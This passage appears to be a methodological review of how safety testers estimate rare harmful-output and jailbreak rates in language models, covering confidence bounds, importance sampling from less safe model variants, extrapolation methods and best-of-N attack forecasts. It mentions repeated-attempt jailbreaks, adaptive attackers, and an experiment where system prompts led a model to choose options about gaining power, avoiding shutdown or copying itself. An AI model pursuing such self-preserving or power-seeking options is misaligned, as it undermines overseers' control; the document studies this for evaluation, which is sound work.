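Sometimes a group should include more than one prompt. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups all the paraphrases of a question together with all their responses, which reduced 195 labelled prompts to 75 groups in one set of tests. If the tester in the running example had used 40 requests in five wordings each, there would be 40 groups. Kaur adds that an expert who sends a model a hundred messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has run only one trial. A second trial would require starting again with a different person or seed.

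Bowyer and colleagues show in simulations that intervals based on grouped standard errors are still too narrow when there is little data. The running example has 200 groups, but only eight of them contain any failures, so its standard error of 0.14 is uncertain. Kaur suggests a beta-binomial model, which estimates both the average failure probability and how much it varies between prompts.

Published results can also mix up prompts and responses. According to the model card Kaur cites for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. With prompts as the unit, the 95% interval is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the developers drew five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of bad responses. If a prompt counted when at least one of its responses was bad, there could have been 4 to 20 bad responses among 1,640,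 a per-response rate of 0.24% to 1.2%.

### Stopping when the result looks good

The bounds so far apply when the tester fixes the number of responses in advance. Suppose a prompt's failure probability is exactly 5.8%, and a tester hopes to show that it is no higher than that. The tester draws 50 responses and stops if none fails. Otherwise, the tester continues to 80 responses and stops if only one has failed. If more have failed, the tester continues to 107 and stops if only two have failed. At each of these points, the Clopper–Pearson bound is at or just below 5.8%, and a test planned for that point alone would have at most a 5% chance of passing. With all three opportunities to stop, the tester has a 9.3% chance of passing. If the tester could keep drawing responses and checking the bound without limit, they would almost certainly pass eventually.

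Starting over has a similar effect. A tester who discards any run of 50 samples that contains a failure and tries again with new seeds has a 40% chance of getting a clean run within ten attempts.

Broadwater suggests saving computation by sampling each prompt until its estimated failure rate stabilises, typically after 20 to 50 responses. This is risky for rare failures because the estimate stays at zero until the first failure, so it looks stable. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 61% chance of producing no failures in 50 responses.

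A tester who wants to check results as they arrive can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that hold at every sample size simultaneously. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) describes how to build one. For each candidate failure rate, the method keeps a running score that rises with evidence against that rate. If the candidate is the true rate, its score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the method can discard any candidate whose score reaches 20.

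Allowing any number of looks at the results loosens the bound. In a simple version that gives all alternative rates equal weight, the upper bound after 1,000 clean responses is 1.0%, compared with 0.3% for a sample size fixed in advance. A cruder formula in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) has a margin of 5.5 percentage points after 1,000 responses, which is too wide to be useful for rare failures. If the tester needs only a few looks, it is simpler to plan them in advance and divide the 5% error probability equally among them. With three planned looks, the bound after a clean result is about 4.1/n instead of 3/n.

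### Bounds on many prompts at once

In the running example, 192 of the 200 prompts produced no failures, but any one of them may still have a failure probability of up to 5.8%. They can't all have failure probabilities that high, because together they would then have produced about 560 failures. The tester also can't claim with 95% confidence that all 192 are below 5.8%. Each prompt's bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so on average as many as ten of the 200 bounds could be wrong.

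To make a claim about all 200 prompts at once, the tester can divide the 5% by 200 and calculate each bound at that stricter level. The bound for a prompt with no failures in 50 responses then rises from 5.8% to 15%. Returning it to 5.8% would take about 140 responses per prompt with no failures, less than three times the original 50, because the required number grows only with the logarithm of the number of prompts.

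The same problem arises when a developer tests many categories of harm and highlights those with no observed failures. If 20 categories each have a true failure rate of 5.8% and the developer draws 50 independent responses in each, on average one category will show no failures by chance.

### Prompts that nobody tested

Suppose all 10,000 responses in the running example had been clean. The 95% upper bound on the average failure rate over those 200 prompts would be 3/10,000, or 0.03%. For the wider population of prompts that the 200 came from, the bound on the per-response failure rate would be fifty times higher, about 3/200, or 1.5%. This is because if 1.5% of that population always fails, as in model B, a random selection of 200 prompts has a 5% chance of missing every bad one, however many responses the tester draws. Showing that the population's rate is below one in a million, without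 assuming anything about how failures are spread, requires about 3 million different prompts.

If researchers write or pick the test prompts by hand instead of selecting them at random, a test with no failures sets no upper limit on the failure rate for other prompts. Kaur explains that all the failures could occur on kinds of prompts that the test set hardly covers but users send constantly. The rewordings tested by Angell and colleagues showed that such prompts can differ only slightly in phrasing from those in the test set.

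Kaur also compared two popular benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Most people don't send harmful requests, so this difference is expected, and it doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent the harmful requests people do send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

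## Estimating failure rates too low to observe directly

It takes about three million samples to show that a single prompt fails less than once in a million responses, and 600 million to show this for each of the 200 prompts in the running example. Researchers can use fewer samples by studying failures where they are common, usually in a less safe variant of the same model, and then calculating how often the same failures occur in the model under test, called the target.

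### Sampling from a less safe variant

Importance sampling estimates a rare event by sampling from a model in which it is common and reweighting the results. For one prompt, the tester takes these steps:

1. Draw n responses from the variant and have the judge mark the failures.
2. Calculate each failure's probability under the target and under the variant, by multiplying the probabilities that each model gives to its tokens.
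3. Divide the target's probability by the variant's. The result is the failure's weight.
4. Add up the weights and divide by n.

estimate = (1/n) × sum over failures of (target probability / variant probability)

Suppose the variant gives a certain harmful answer once in 100 responses and the target gives it once in a million. The answer's weight is the ratio of these rates, 1/10,000. It appears about five times in 500 responses from the variant. Multiplying five by the weight and dividing by 500 gives one in a million, which is the target's rate. The weighting works the same way for every other harmful answer, so the estimate is correct on average.

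The method works only if the variant can produce every failure that the target can. A failure with zero probability under the variant never appears in the samples, so the estimate omits its contribution to the target's failure rate. Untruncated sampling from the variant meets this condition, but top-p or top-k sampling can break it. The target's probabilities in step 2 should be computed with the product's temperature and truncation settings.

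The ideal variant would produce nothing but failures, in the same proportions as the target does. If p is the target's failure probability, the ideal variant gives each failure a probability of

target probability / p

Every weight then equals p, so a single response would give p exactly. Testers can't build this variant without already knowing p, but they can try to approximate the variant.

A variant can help a great deal even if it is far from ideal. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and the tester can sample 500 responses. Direct sampling has a 95% chance of producing no failures, which gives an estimate of zero, and a single failure gives an estimate 20 times too high. The relative error, meaning the standard error divided by the true rate, is √((1 − p)/(np)), or about 450%. Suppose instead that the tester samples from a variant that fails half the time, with its failures in the right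 proportions. Each failure has a weight of 0.0002, and the tester will see about 250 of them, give or take 11, so the relative error is about 4.5%. Direct sampling would need about five million responses to reach the same relative error.

### Matching the variant to the target

Real variants do not fail in the right proportions. Making a variant less safe produces more failures, but it also moves the variant further from the target and makes the weights more uneven. Angell and colleagues bring the variant closer to the target in two ways. With mixing, they average the variant's probabilities with the target's at every token. With switching, the variant generates the first few tokens and the target generates the rest.

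Both adjustments limit the weights. In an equal mixture, the target's probability for a token can be at most twice the mixture's. Over a 200-token response, the product of these ratios could still reach 2^200. If sampling switches to the target after ten tokens, the later ratios all equal 1, and no weight can exceed 2^10, or 1,024. Switching probably works best on models like those Qi and colleagues tested, which often continued a harmful answer once it had begun.

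The tester still has to choose how unsafe to make the variant, how much to mix and when to switch. Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, which looks for the candidate with the smallest KL divergence from the ideal variant. They draw one batch of responses from a random assortment of candidates and weight the failures as in importance sampling. Each candidate's score is then

average of (weight × log of the candidate's probability for the response), counting non-failures as zero

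The highest score goes to the candidate most likely to produce the failures that the target would produce. The same batch works for all candidates, so comparing them requires no further sampling. Angell and colleagues chose a candidate for each model using 10% of the StrongREJECT requests, then used it for every request.

Estimates from 1,000 variant responses per request mostly agreed with those from the 10,000 direct samples. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling for the same accuracy, and with 500 responses it could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. In the toy case it needed 10,000 times fewer samples, so the variants used here were probably far from ideal.

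The method also worked on harmless requests. Angell and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 20 leading questions designed to invite flattery and 20 to invite invented facts, such as one about the mating habits of the fictional Pacific tree octopus. A response counted as a failure if a model judge scored it at least 50 out of 100 both for showing the trait and for coherence. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer failure.

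*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results. With 1,024 samples on Llama-3.1-8B, the method's average estimates were off by 31% to 129% in three categories of harm. But the variant model used in this test hardly made failures more common. On the disinformation prompt, it failed 2.3% of the time, while the target failed 2.6% of the time. At a rate that high, an estimate from 1,024 direct samples would typically be off by only about 19%, so there was little for importance sampling to improve. The result suggests that the method depends on careful tuning, but it provides little evidence about how the method performs on rarer failures.

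### Huge weights and missing failures

A response's weight is the product of the probability ratios for its tokens, so small differences between the models compound. For a 200-token response, the weight is about 17,000 if the target gives each token a probability 5% higher than the variant does, and about 1/29,000 if each probability is 5% lower.

A few large weights can then dominate the estimate. Suppose 200 of 500 responses are failures, 199 of them with a weight of 0.0002 and one with a weight of 0.05. The estimate is 0.018%, and more than half of it comes from one response. Testers can detect this with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 3, so the 200 failures give about as much information as three equally weighted ones. Testers cannot use the Clopper–Pearson bound on such a sample, because it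 assumes that every failure counts the same.

The judge's false alarms can also have huge weights. In the toy case, the target gives a safe response 99.99% of the time and the variant does so half the time, so a typical safe response has a weight of about 2. One that the judge wrongly flags counts as much as 10,000 real failures and adds 0.4 percentage points to an estimate that should be 0.01%. Reviewers should therefore start with the flagged responses that have the largest weights.

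The problem is harder to detect when the variant rarely produces one kind of failure. Suppose the target gives one kind of harmful answer once in a million responses and a second kind once in 100,000. The variant gives the first kind half the time, but the second kind only as often as the target does. In 99.5% of tests with 500 responses, the second kind never appears, and the estimate is about one in a million, which is eleven times too low. In the other 0.5%, it appears with a weight of 1, and the estimate is at least 0.2%, about 180 times too high. The estimates are correct on average, but almost every individual test underestimates the failure rate. The effective sample size does not reveal this, because when the second kind is missing, the 250 or so observed failures all have equal weights.

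Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that pushing a model towards failures can concentrate it on the few that are easiest to find, a problem they call under-coverage. This is one reason to doubt the smallest numbers in the earlier comparison of rewordings, such as Phi-4's failure rate of 5 in a trillion. That rate may be accurate, or the variant may have missed the failures Phi-4 is most likely to produce.

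Changing the definition of a failure can create the same gap. Liu and colleagues used a small model that writes children's stories and counted a story as a failure if a toxicity classifier scored it 5 or higher. Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate within about 3% of the rate from direct sampling. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold to 3 and reused the same samples, the estimate was 58% too low. The variant had been tuned to produce extremely toxic stories, so it produced too few of the milder stories that now counted as failures. A tester who widens the definition should therefore choose the variant again and draw new samples.

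### Extending a trend from one model to the other

Logit path extrapolation, a method introduced in 2026, also uses a less safe variant but needs no weights. It blends the logits of the two models at every token:

blended logits = α × target logits + (1 − α) × variant logits

The blend changes from the variant at α = 0 to the target at α = 1. The tester measures the failure rate at values of α where failures are common, plots the logarithm of the rate against α, and extends a straight line through the points to α = 1. For example, if the rate is 10% at α = 0.4 and 1% at α = 0.6, it falls tenfold for every 0.2 increase in α, and the line predicts a rate of 0.01% for the target.

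If a single token decides between refusing and complying, blending the logits multiplies the odds of compliance by a constant factor for each equal step in α, so the logarithm of the odds is exactly linear in α. At low rates the odds are almost the same as the rate, so the logarithm of the rate should be close to linear too. The method's developers therefore fit the line only to rates below 50%. For whole responses, they observed the linear trend but did not prove it.

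They tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. For each request, they first lowered α from 0.95 in steps of 0.05, drawing ten responses at each value, until at least half complied. They then worked back towards the target, drawing up to 100 responses at each value, and stopped when none complied. Finally, they fitted the line.

To check the results, they drew 100,000 direct samples per request. They kept only requests for which the target never complied in 100 responses, and divided these by whether it complied at least once in 100,000. They then measured how often a method gave a higher estimate to a request with at least one compliant response than to a request with none. Logit path extrapolation sorted the requests as well as direct sampling that used up to 30 times as many responses, and better than importance sampling.

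The 30-fold saving is for ranking requests, which is easier than estimating their failure rates. A method whose estimates were all 100 times too high would rank the requests just as well. The grouping also depends on the judge, because even very rare false alarms add up over 100,000 responses. Importance sampling in this comparison drew from the variant without mixing or switching, so the test does not show that extrapolation beats the full method of Angell and colleagues. A correct ranking may still be enough to find which prompts need more testing.

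The main danger is that the trend changes at values of α where nobody has measured it. In the earlier example with two kinds of harmful answer, the first kind falls from half of all responses to one in a million as α rises, while the second stays near one in 100,000. The tester sees only the first kind at every α where failures are common, so extrapolating the fitted line gives a rate of one in a million, but the true rate levels off at about 11 in a million. Importance sampling would occasionally reveal the second kind through a huge weight, but a fitted line gives no sign of it. Measuring closer to α = 1 reduces the risk but takes more samples.

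### Sampling without a variant

Other methods avoid these mismatches by generating all text with the target itself and directing more of the effort towards failures.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a Markov chain, a sequence in which each response is a revision of the one before. At each step, they cut the current response at a random point and let the target write a new ending. They keep the new version if it scores higher on the property of interest. If it scores lower, they keep it with a probability that shrinks as the drop in score grows. Over a long run, the chain visits each response with a probability of

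target probability × exp(b × score) / Z

where b sets the strength of the push and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This has the same form as the optimum of fine-tuning, with the score in place of the reward.

To recover the target's own rates, Dorman and colleagues ran chains at several values of b and combined them with 200,000 ordinary samples. Each value of b has its own unknown Z, but because all the runs are based on the same model, they could estimate every Z by solving a set of simultaneous equations. The target's probabilities cancel out of the weights, so the method needs only the text of the responses and their scores.

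Dorman and colleagues used a harmless test, measuring how often a model trained on young children's stories writes text that a standard readability formula rates as very hard to read. With about 400 million generated tokens for each method, the chains could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could. In the extreme tail, doubling the chains' length changed some estimates by nearly their full size, so they consider those estimates probably right only to within an order of magnitude.

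The extreme responses were often not difficult prose. One repeated the syllable "ru" more than 50 times, which the formula counts as a very long word. A safety test that searches for the highest scores could likewise find mostly responses that the judge wrongly scores high, so people should read the responses it finds.

The chain also needs a score that rises as a response gets closer to failure. With only a pass-or-fail verdict, the chain has no guidance until it reaches a failure by chance. When Yang and colleagues tested the method on events with known probabilities, it found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. They attribute this to the method's small local revisions, which rarely lead to a failure unlike anything the chain has already visited.

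Liu and colleagues start many responses at once and pause them at regular intervals. At each pause, they copy the partial responses that look most likely to end in failure and drop some of the others, adjusting the weights so that the total stays the same. For example, a partial response with a weight of 1/100 might become ten copies with a weight of 1/1,000 each. If three of those copies end in failure, they add 3/1,000 to the estimated failure rate. The estimate is correct on average however the tester judges which responses are likely to fail, even if the definition of a failure later changes.

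Poor guesses about which partial responses are likely to end in failure still make individual estimates unreliable. In one story-writing test with a failure rate of about 1 in 80,000, Liu and colleagues used 14,336 samples per run. When they grouped partial responses at random, 91% of runs found no failures. When they used the model's internal activity to group the responses, only 3% to 9% of runs found none, and the best version was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Even then, the spread of estimates between runs was larger than the failure rate itself.

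### Random prompts and closed models

Work on this problem in language models began with Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), which addressed a narrower question. They built prompts from randomly drawn tokens, such as Spanish words or fragments of Python code, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. They used greedy decoding, so all the randomness came from the prompt. The true rates were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and they limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model.

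Two approaches beat direct sampling in tests on transformers with one, two and four layers. Importance sampling, the more accurate of the two, drew prompts that favoured a chosen token and reweighted them. One version built these prompts with a Markov chain that replaced a single token at a time, and it did best on the larger models. The other approach, activation extrapolation, used the model's internal activity on ordinary prompts to estimate how often that activity would reach values that produce the token. Its best version split each record of activity into two parts, treated the parts as independent and recombined them, turning n samples into n² artificial ones.

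Wu and Hilton still see a reason to pursue methods that don't require finding a failure. For example, a model might output a cryptographic hash of its prompt, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. Finding a prompt that produces a particular code would be practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. Importance sampling would face the same difficulty with a model that fails only on a secret trigger.

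Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found on the same benchmark that importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton's scoring had hidden this problem because it adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. It scored better than a less biased method when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, and usually worse when the scoring penalised overestimates and underestimates equally. For a safety test, overestimates may be preferable.

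Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer worried about one token could block it, and that the failures that matter involve longer text. They also estimate the failure probability across a set of prompts, whereas Angell and colleagues estimate it for each prompt separately.

Most of these methods are also unavailable to outside testers of closed models. Angell and colleagues need the weights to make the variant, and importance sampling requires token probabilities from both models. Dorman and colleagues say their method could run through an ordinary commercial interface, but the interface would have to let testers supply the beginning of a response for the model to continue.

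Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid this requirement by varying the prompt instead of the response. They tested ten open models and two closed ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for wasteful behaviour such as extremely long answers. Their method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If 10% of prompts produce answers above a first length, and 10% of those produce answers above a second, greater length, the rate for the second length is 1%. By repeatedly altering the prompts that came closest to the rare event, they could estimate small probabilities with as few as 200 queries. But the prompts were strings of tokens generated from another model's vocabulary, unlike anything a normal user would write. Eshra and colleagues say the rates are for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate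 how often the behaviour occurs in use.

### Checking an estimate against a known rate

Any of these methods can be checked against a very large direct sample, but the check becomes less reliable as failures get rarer, which is when the methods are most needed. Angell and colleagues left out requests that produced no failures in 10,000 direct samples, so every remaining request had a measured failure rate of at least 1 in 10,000. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 had about a 10% chance of being included, and its measured rate would then have been at least ten times too high. Their comparison therefore cannot show how accurate importance sampling is for failures much rarer than 1 in 10,000.

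Larger samples make it possible to measure lower failure rates, but even lower rates remain hard to estimate. For their story-writing test, Liu and colleagues drew more than a million direct samples, which contained about 13 failures. A count that small is typically off by about 28%, so the 1% error they report for one version of their method is partly luck. Wu and Hilton used 4.3 billion samples, but a token with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times.

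Yang and colleagues instead chose more than 300 events whose probabilities they could reliably establish by other means, such as certain tokens appearing in a response. They tested a new way of making the variant on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma 2 model with 2.6 billion parameters. For token events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the new method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even after counting the computation needed to make the variant. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates in this range were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

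Harmful answers can take many forms and need a judge to identify them, so estimates for real safety failures may be less accurate than estimates for these much simpler events. Estimates that were off by a factor of 16 would still clearly distinguish a prompt that fails once in 100,000 responses from one that fails once in 100 million, but they would be far too inaccurate to show whether retraining had halved a failure rate.

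## Predicting failures over more attempts and more prompts

After release, users may repeat one request thousands of times, and together they will send far more kinds of prompts than any test contains. A tester can predict the effect of more attempts by extrapolating from the outputs already sampled for each prompt. Predicting the effect of more prompts is harder because it requires estimating failure probabilities for prompts nobody has tried.

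### More attempts at the same prompts

Suppose half of the prompts in a test produce a failure within 100 attempts, and the developer wants to know what share would do so within 1,000. If every prompt had the same failure probability, each further 100 attempts would halve the share of prompts with no failure so far. Only 0.1% would still have no failure after 1,000 attempts, so the predicted at-least-one rate would be 99.9%. That is almost certainly too high, because the prompts most likely to fail do so early and the remaining ones are less likely to fail.

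A second simple method uses each prompt's observed failure rate as p in 1 − (1 − p)^N. It tends to predict too low a rate, because it treats a prompt with no failures in the test as one that can never fail. In the running example, it predicts that 4% of prompts will fail within 500 attempts, and still 4% within 5,000.

SABER, the method introduced in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoids both errors by modelling how failure probabilities vary between prompts. It assumes these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. When α is below 1, as it often was in the paper's tests, many prompts have failure probabilities close to zero. The tester fits a beta-binomial model by counting the failures for each prompt and finding the α and β that make those counts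 most likely. A prompt with no failures in 100 attempts then counts as evidence that its failure probability is low, but not that it is zero.

The prediction for large N depends on the shape of the curve near zero. After N attempts, most of the unbroken prompts are ones with a failure probability below about 1/N. In a beta distribution, the share of prompts below a small value x is roughly proportional to x^α. The unbroken share is therefore roughly proportional to (1/N)^α:

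unbroken share after N attempts ≈ C × N^(−α)

C is a constant that depends on α and β. The tester doesn't need to calculate it, because the test has already measured the unbroken share after some smaller number of attempts, n. Dividing the formula for N by the same formula for n cancels C and gives what the paper calls the anchored version:

unbroken share after N = unbroken share after n × (n/N)^α

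In the example, half of the prompts are unbroken after 100 attempts. If α is 0.4, the unbroken share after 1,000 attempts is 0.5 × (1/10)^0.4, or about 20%. The predicted at-least-one rate is therefore about 80%, compared with 99.9% if all prompts were alike. Reaching 95% would take about 32,000 attempts instead of about 430.

A smaller α means slower growth because more of the prompts have failure probabilities near zero. The paper mistakenly reverses this relationship when discussing how many attempts an attacker needs, but its formulas are consistent with the calculation above.

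*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) showed that this kind of growth doesn't require a beta distribution. The paper proved that the unbroken share falls as a power of the number of attempts if the distribution of failure probabilities follows a power law near zero. Under mild conditions, the reverse is also true. The paper tested this on existing data from attacks on several models, using 159 harmful requests. Each request's chance of remaining unbroken fell exponentially, as (1 − p)^N implies, but the average over requests fell as a power law for most models. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose at-least-one rate rose faster than a power law allows. Every request had broken this model within the sampling budget, so there were no very resistant requests to slow the growth.

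### How accurate the predictions were

The SABER paper also used 159 harmful requests. It tested all 12 combinations of three automated attack methods, two models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. The attack method generated a new version of the request for each attempt. The researchers used 100 attempts per request to predict the at-least-one rate for 1,000 attempts, then compared the prediction with the measured rate.

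Across the 12 combinations in the paper's results table, SABER's error averaged 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method that uses each prompt's observed share. (The introduction gives 1.25 for SABER, which doesn't match the table.) SABER's largest error was a prediction of 82.5% when the measured rate was 88.6%. In the same case, the simple method predicted 67.0%. SABER predicted too low a rate in nine combinations and too high a rate in two, so its predictions are probably slight underestimates.

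The method doesn't need a large test. With 50 attempts per request the average error was 2.3 points, and with 200 it was 1.3. Using 40 requests instead of 159 raised the error from 1.7 to 2.9 points. Errors were also higher when the number of attempts varied randomly between requests, as it might in data from ordinary users.

The paper derives a confidence interval from the uncertainty in α. If α could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, the prediction in the example above would range from 75% to 84%. This interval doesn't account for uncertainty in the starting figure of 50% or the possibility that a beta distribution is the wrong shape.

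The same judges produced both the data for the predictions and the measured rates, so the test shows how well SABER predicts a judge's verdicts. Because false alarms accumulate over many attempts, SABER could predict the judged rate accurately and still greatly overstate the real rate.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, tested a similar beta-binomial method on mathematics problems, programming problems and harmful requests. They compared its predictions with rates measured from 10,000 samples per prompt and found it more accurate than two earlier approaches. One of these fits a straight line to the logarithm of the at-least-one rate against the logarithm of the number of attempts, and it sometimes predicted rates above 100%.

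Kazdan and colleagues explain that the straight line predicts poorly because it treats the points on the curve as independent measurements, although they all come from the same responses, and ignores that some points are much noisier than others. The power law may also appear only after many attempts. For example, the unbroken share could be the sum of a large part that shrinks quickly and a small part that shrinks slowly. A short test would then mostly measure the quick part, while the slow part would determine the rate at large N.

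They also recommend taking more of the samples from resistant prompts, because these determine the rate at large N. Their procedure always samples next from the prompt with the fewest failures so far, breaking ties by choosing the one with the fewest attempts. In simulations, this helped most when a few prompts were much more resistant than the rest. On the real datasets, they could not clearly separate its benefit from that of the beta-binomial fit.

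Sampling more responses to each prompt does not correct a wrong choice of distribution. Kazdan and colleagues show that as the number of samples grows, the method converges to the best-fitting beta distribution, whose predictions may still differ from the true rates. They could not check failure probabilities below about 1 in 10,000, and acknowledge that AI developers need predictions for several orders of magnitude more attempts than they studied.

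### Prompts that never fail

A beta distribution gives no prompt a failure probability of exactly zero, so SABER predicts that every prompt will eventually fail. If some prompts never fail in practice, for instance because a filter blocks every harmful response, the at-least-one rate levels off below 100%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that a single beta distribution could not describe its data, in which some prompts failed on nearly every attempt and many never failed in 100. The SABER paper suggests adding a share π of prompts that cannot fail. The formula becomes

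at-least-one rate after N attempts = (1 − π) × (1 − C × N^(−α))

and the rate can then never rise above 1 − π.

This choice strongly affects the predictions in the running example, where eight prompts each failed five times in 50 attempts and the other 192 never failed. The best-fitting single beta distribution, with an α of about 0.015, predicts that 7% of prompts will fail within 500 attempts and 10% within 5,000. If the other 192 prompts cannot fail at all, the share of prompts that fail stays at 4%.

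The original 10,000 responses contain little evidence about whether the 192 prompts would fail over thousands of attempts. The tester could get more evidence by sampling 500 responses per prompt instead of 50. If the single beta distribution is right, about six more of the 200 prompts should fail. If none do, the version with a share of unbreakable prompts becomes much more plausible, although some prompts may still have failure probabilities too low for this test to detect.

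### Attempts that learn from earlier ones

SABER and the method of Kazdan and colleagues both assume that attempts are independent and that a prompt's failure probability never changes. These assumptions are reasonable for a program that retries automatically, or for many users who ask the same question separately, but they poorly describe an attacker who reads each refusal and adjusts the next attempt. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude such attackers from their predictions.

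Suppose an attacker's chance of success starts at 0.1% per attempt and doubles after every 100 attempts. Within 500 attempts, the attacker has a 96% chance of at least one success, compared with 39% if the chance per attempt had stayed at 0.1%. A test that stopped after the first 100 attempts would not have shown this increase. Assuming a constant chance can also overestimate the risk if a provider suspends accounts that repeatedly send harmful requests.

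Independent sampling can therefore predict the risk from repetition, but testing against persistent attackers requires an attacker that adapts, like the one Gray Swan used on the Beam model.

### The worst prompt in a larger set

Jones and colleagues use the most dangerous prompts in a small test set to forecast the failure probability of the worst prompt in a much larger set. The test prompts they use include ones that have never produced an observed failure.

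Suppose a tester has estimated the failure probability of 1,000 prompts. The largest is 10^−6, and the tenth largest is 10^−8, which is roughly the maximum expected in a random set of 100 prompts. The method assumes that the size of the exponent shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Here it shrinks from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. The exponent would then be 4.5 for 10,000 prompts and about 3.4 for 100,000, so the worst prompt among 100,000 should have a failure probability of about 4 × 10^−4. A user who found that prompt and sent it 1,000 times would have about a 34% chance of at least one failure.

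| Number of prompts | Forecast for the worst prompt | If the probability itself rose 100-fold each time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 | certain to fail |

The last column extrapolates from the same two measurements but assumes instead that every tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the failure probability by 100. At 100,000 prompts, the two forecasts already differ by a factor of about 24, so the forecast depends heavily on the assumed distribution of the highest failure probabilities (the tail).

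The full method uses ten points instead of two. Jones and colleagues convert each failure probability p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. They take the ten prompts with the highest scores and plot each score against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. They fit a straight line through these points and extend it to rarer prompts.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives some support for a straight line. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families. In the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues chose this family partly by analogy with the regular way a language model's prediction error falls during training, but they did not prove that failure probabilities belong to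 it.

A forecast from ten prompts is also sensitive to chance. If the largest failure probability in the example had been 10^−5 instead of 10^−6, a line through the same two points would give a failure probability of 1.1% for the worst of 100,000 prompts. If it had been 10^−7, the forecast would be about 4 in a million. Fitting the line to ten points reduces this sensitivity, but the highest point still affects the forecast considerably.

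### Results on Anthropic's models

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model generated 100,000 different requests. They used a test set of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

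The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a log-normal baseline. The baseline fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts, whereas the forecast fits a line to the highest ten. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A developer who relies on a single forecast therefore risks a very large error.

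Underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. The method of Jones and colleagues underestimated the worst prompt's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline. Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the method's average error by 0.68 orders of magnitude and the baseline's by 0.08.

The researchers also forecast the share of prompts whose probability of producing an undesired output exceeded a chosen level, such as 50%, when such prompts seemed too rare to appear in the test set. These forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about six, compared with 2,000 or more for the baseline.

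Another experiment used system prompts for ordinary assistants instead of attacks. A model generated about 100,000 of them, in areas such as sales and medicine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered multiple-choice questions under these prompts, with one option in each question involving gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecast for the system prompt most likely to produce that option was wrong by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. When no system prompt in the test set had made the bad option the more likely one, the error was 14 points for the forecast and 18 for the baseline. The advantage was therefore smaller in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. Multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what a model does when it acts freely.

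Forecasts can also help testers decide where to focus their effort. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between generating more attack prompts with a cheaper model and generating fewer with a more expensive one. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

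### Stand-ins for real failures

For most of the misuse results, Jones and colleagues used a proxy for the probability of a harmful answer, usually the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence containing a key fact. They could calculate this directly from the token probabilities, whereas sampling enough responses to 100,000 prompts for each substance would have taken too much compute. For some tests, they used the probability of a single keyword, given the beginning of that sentence.

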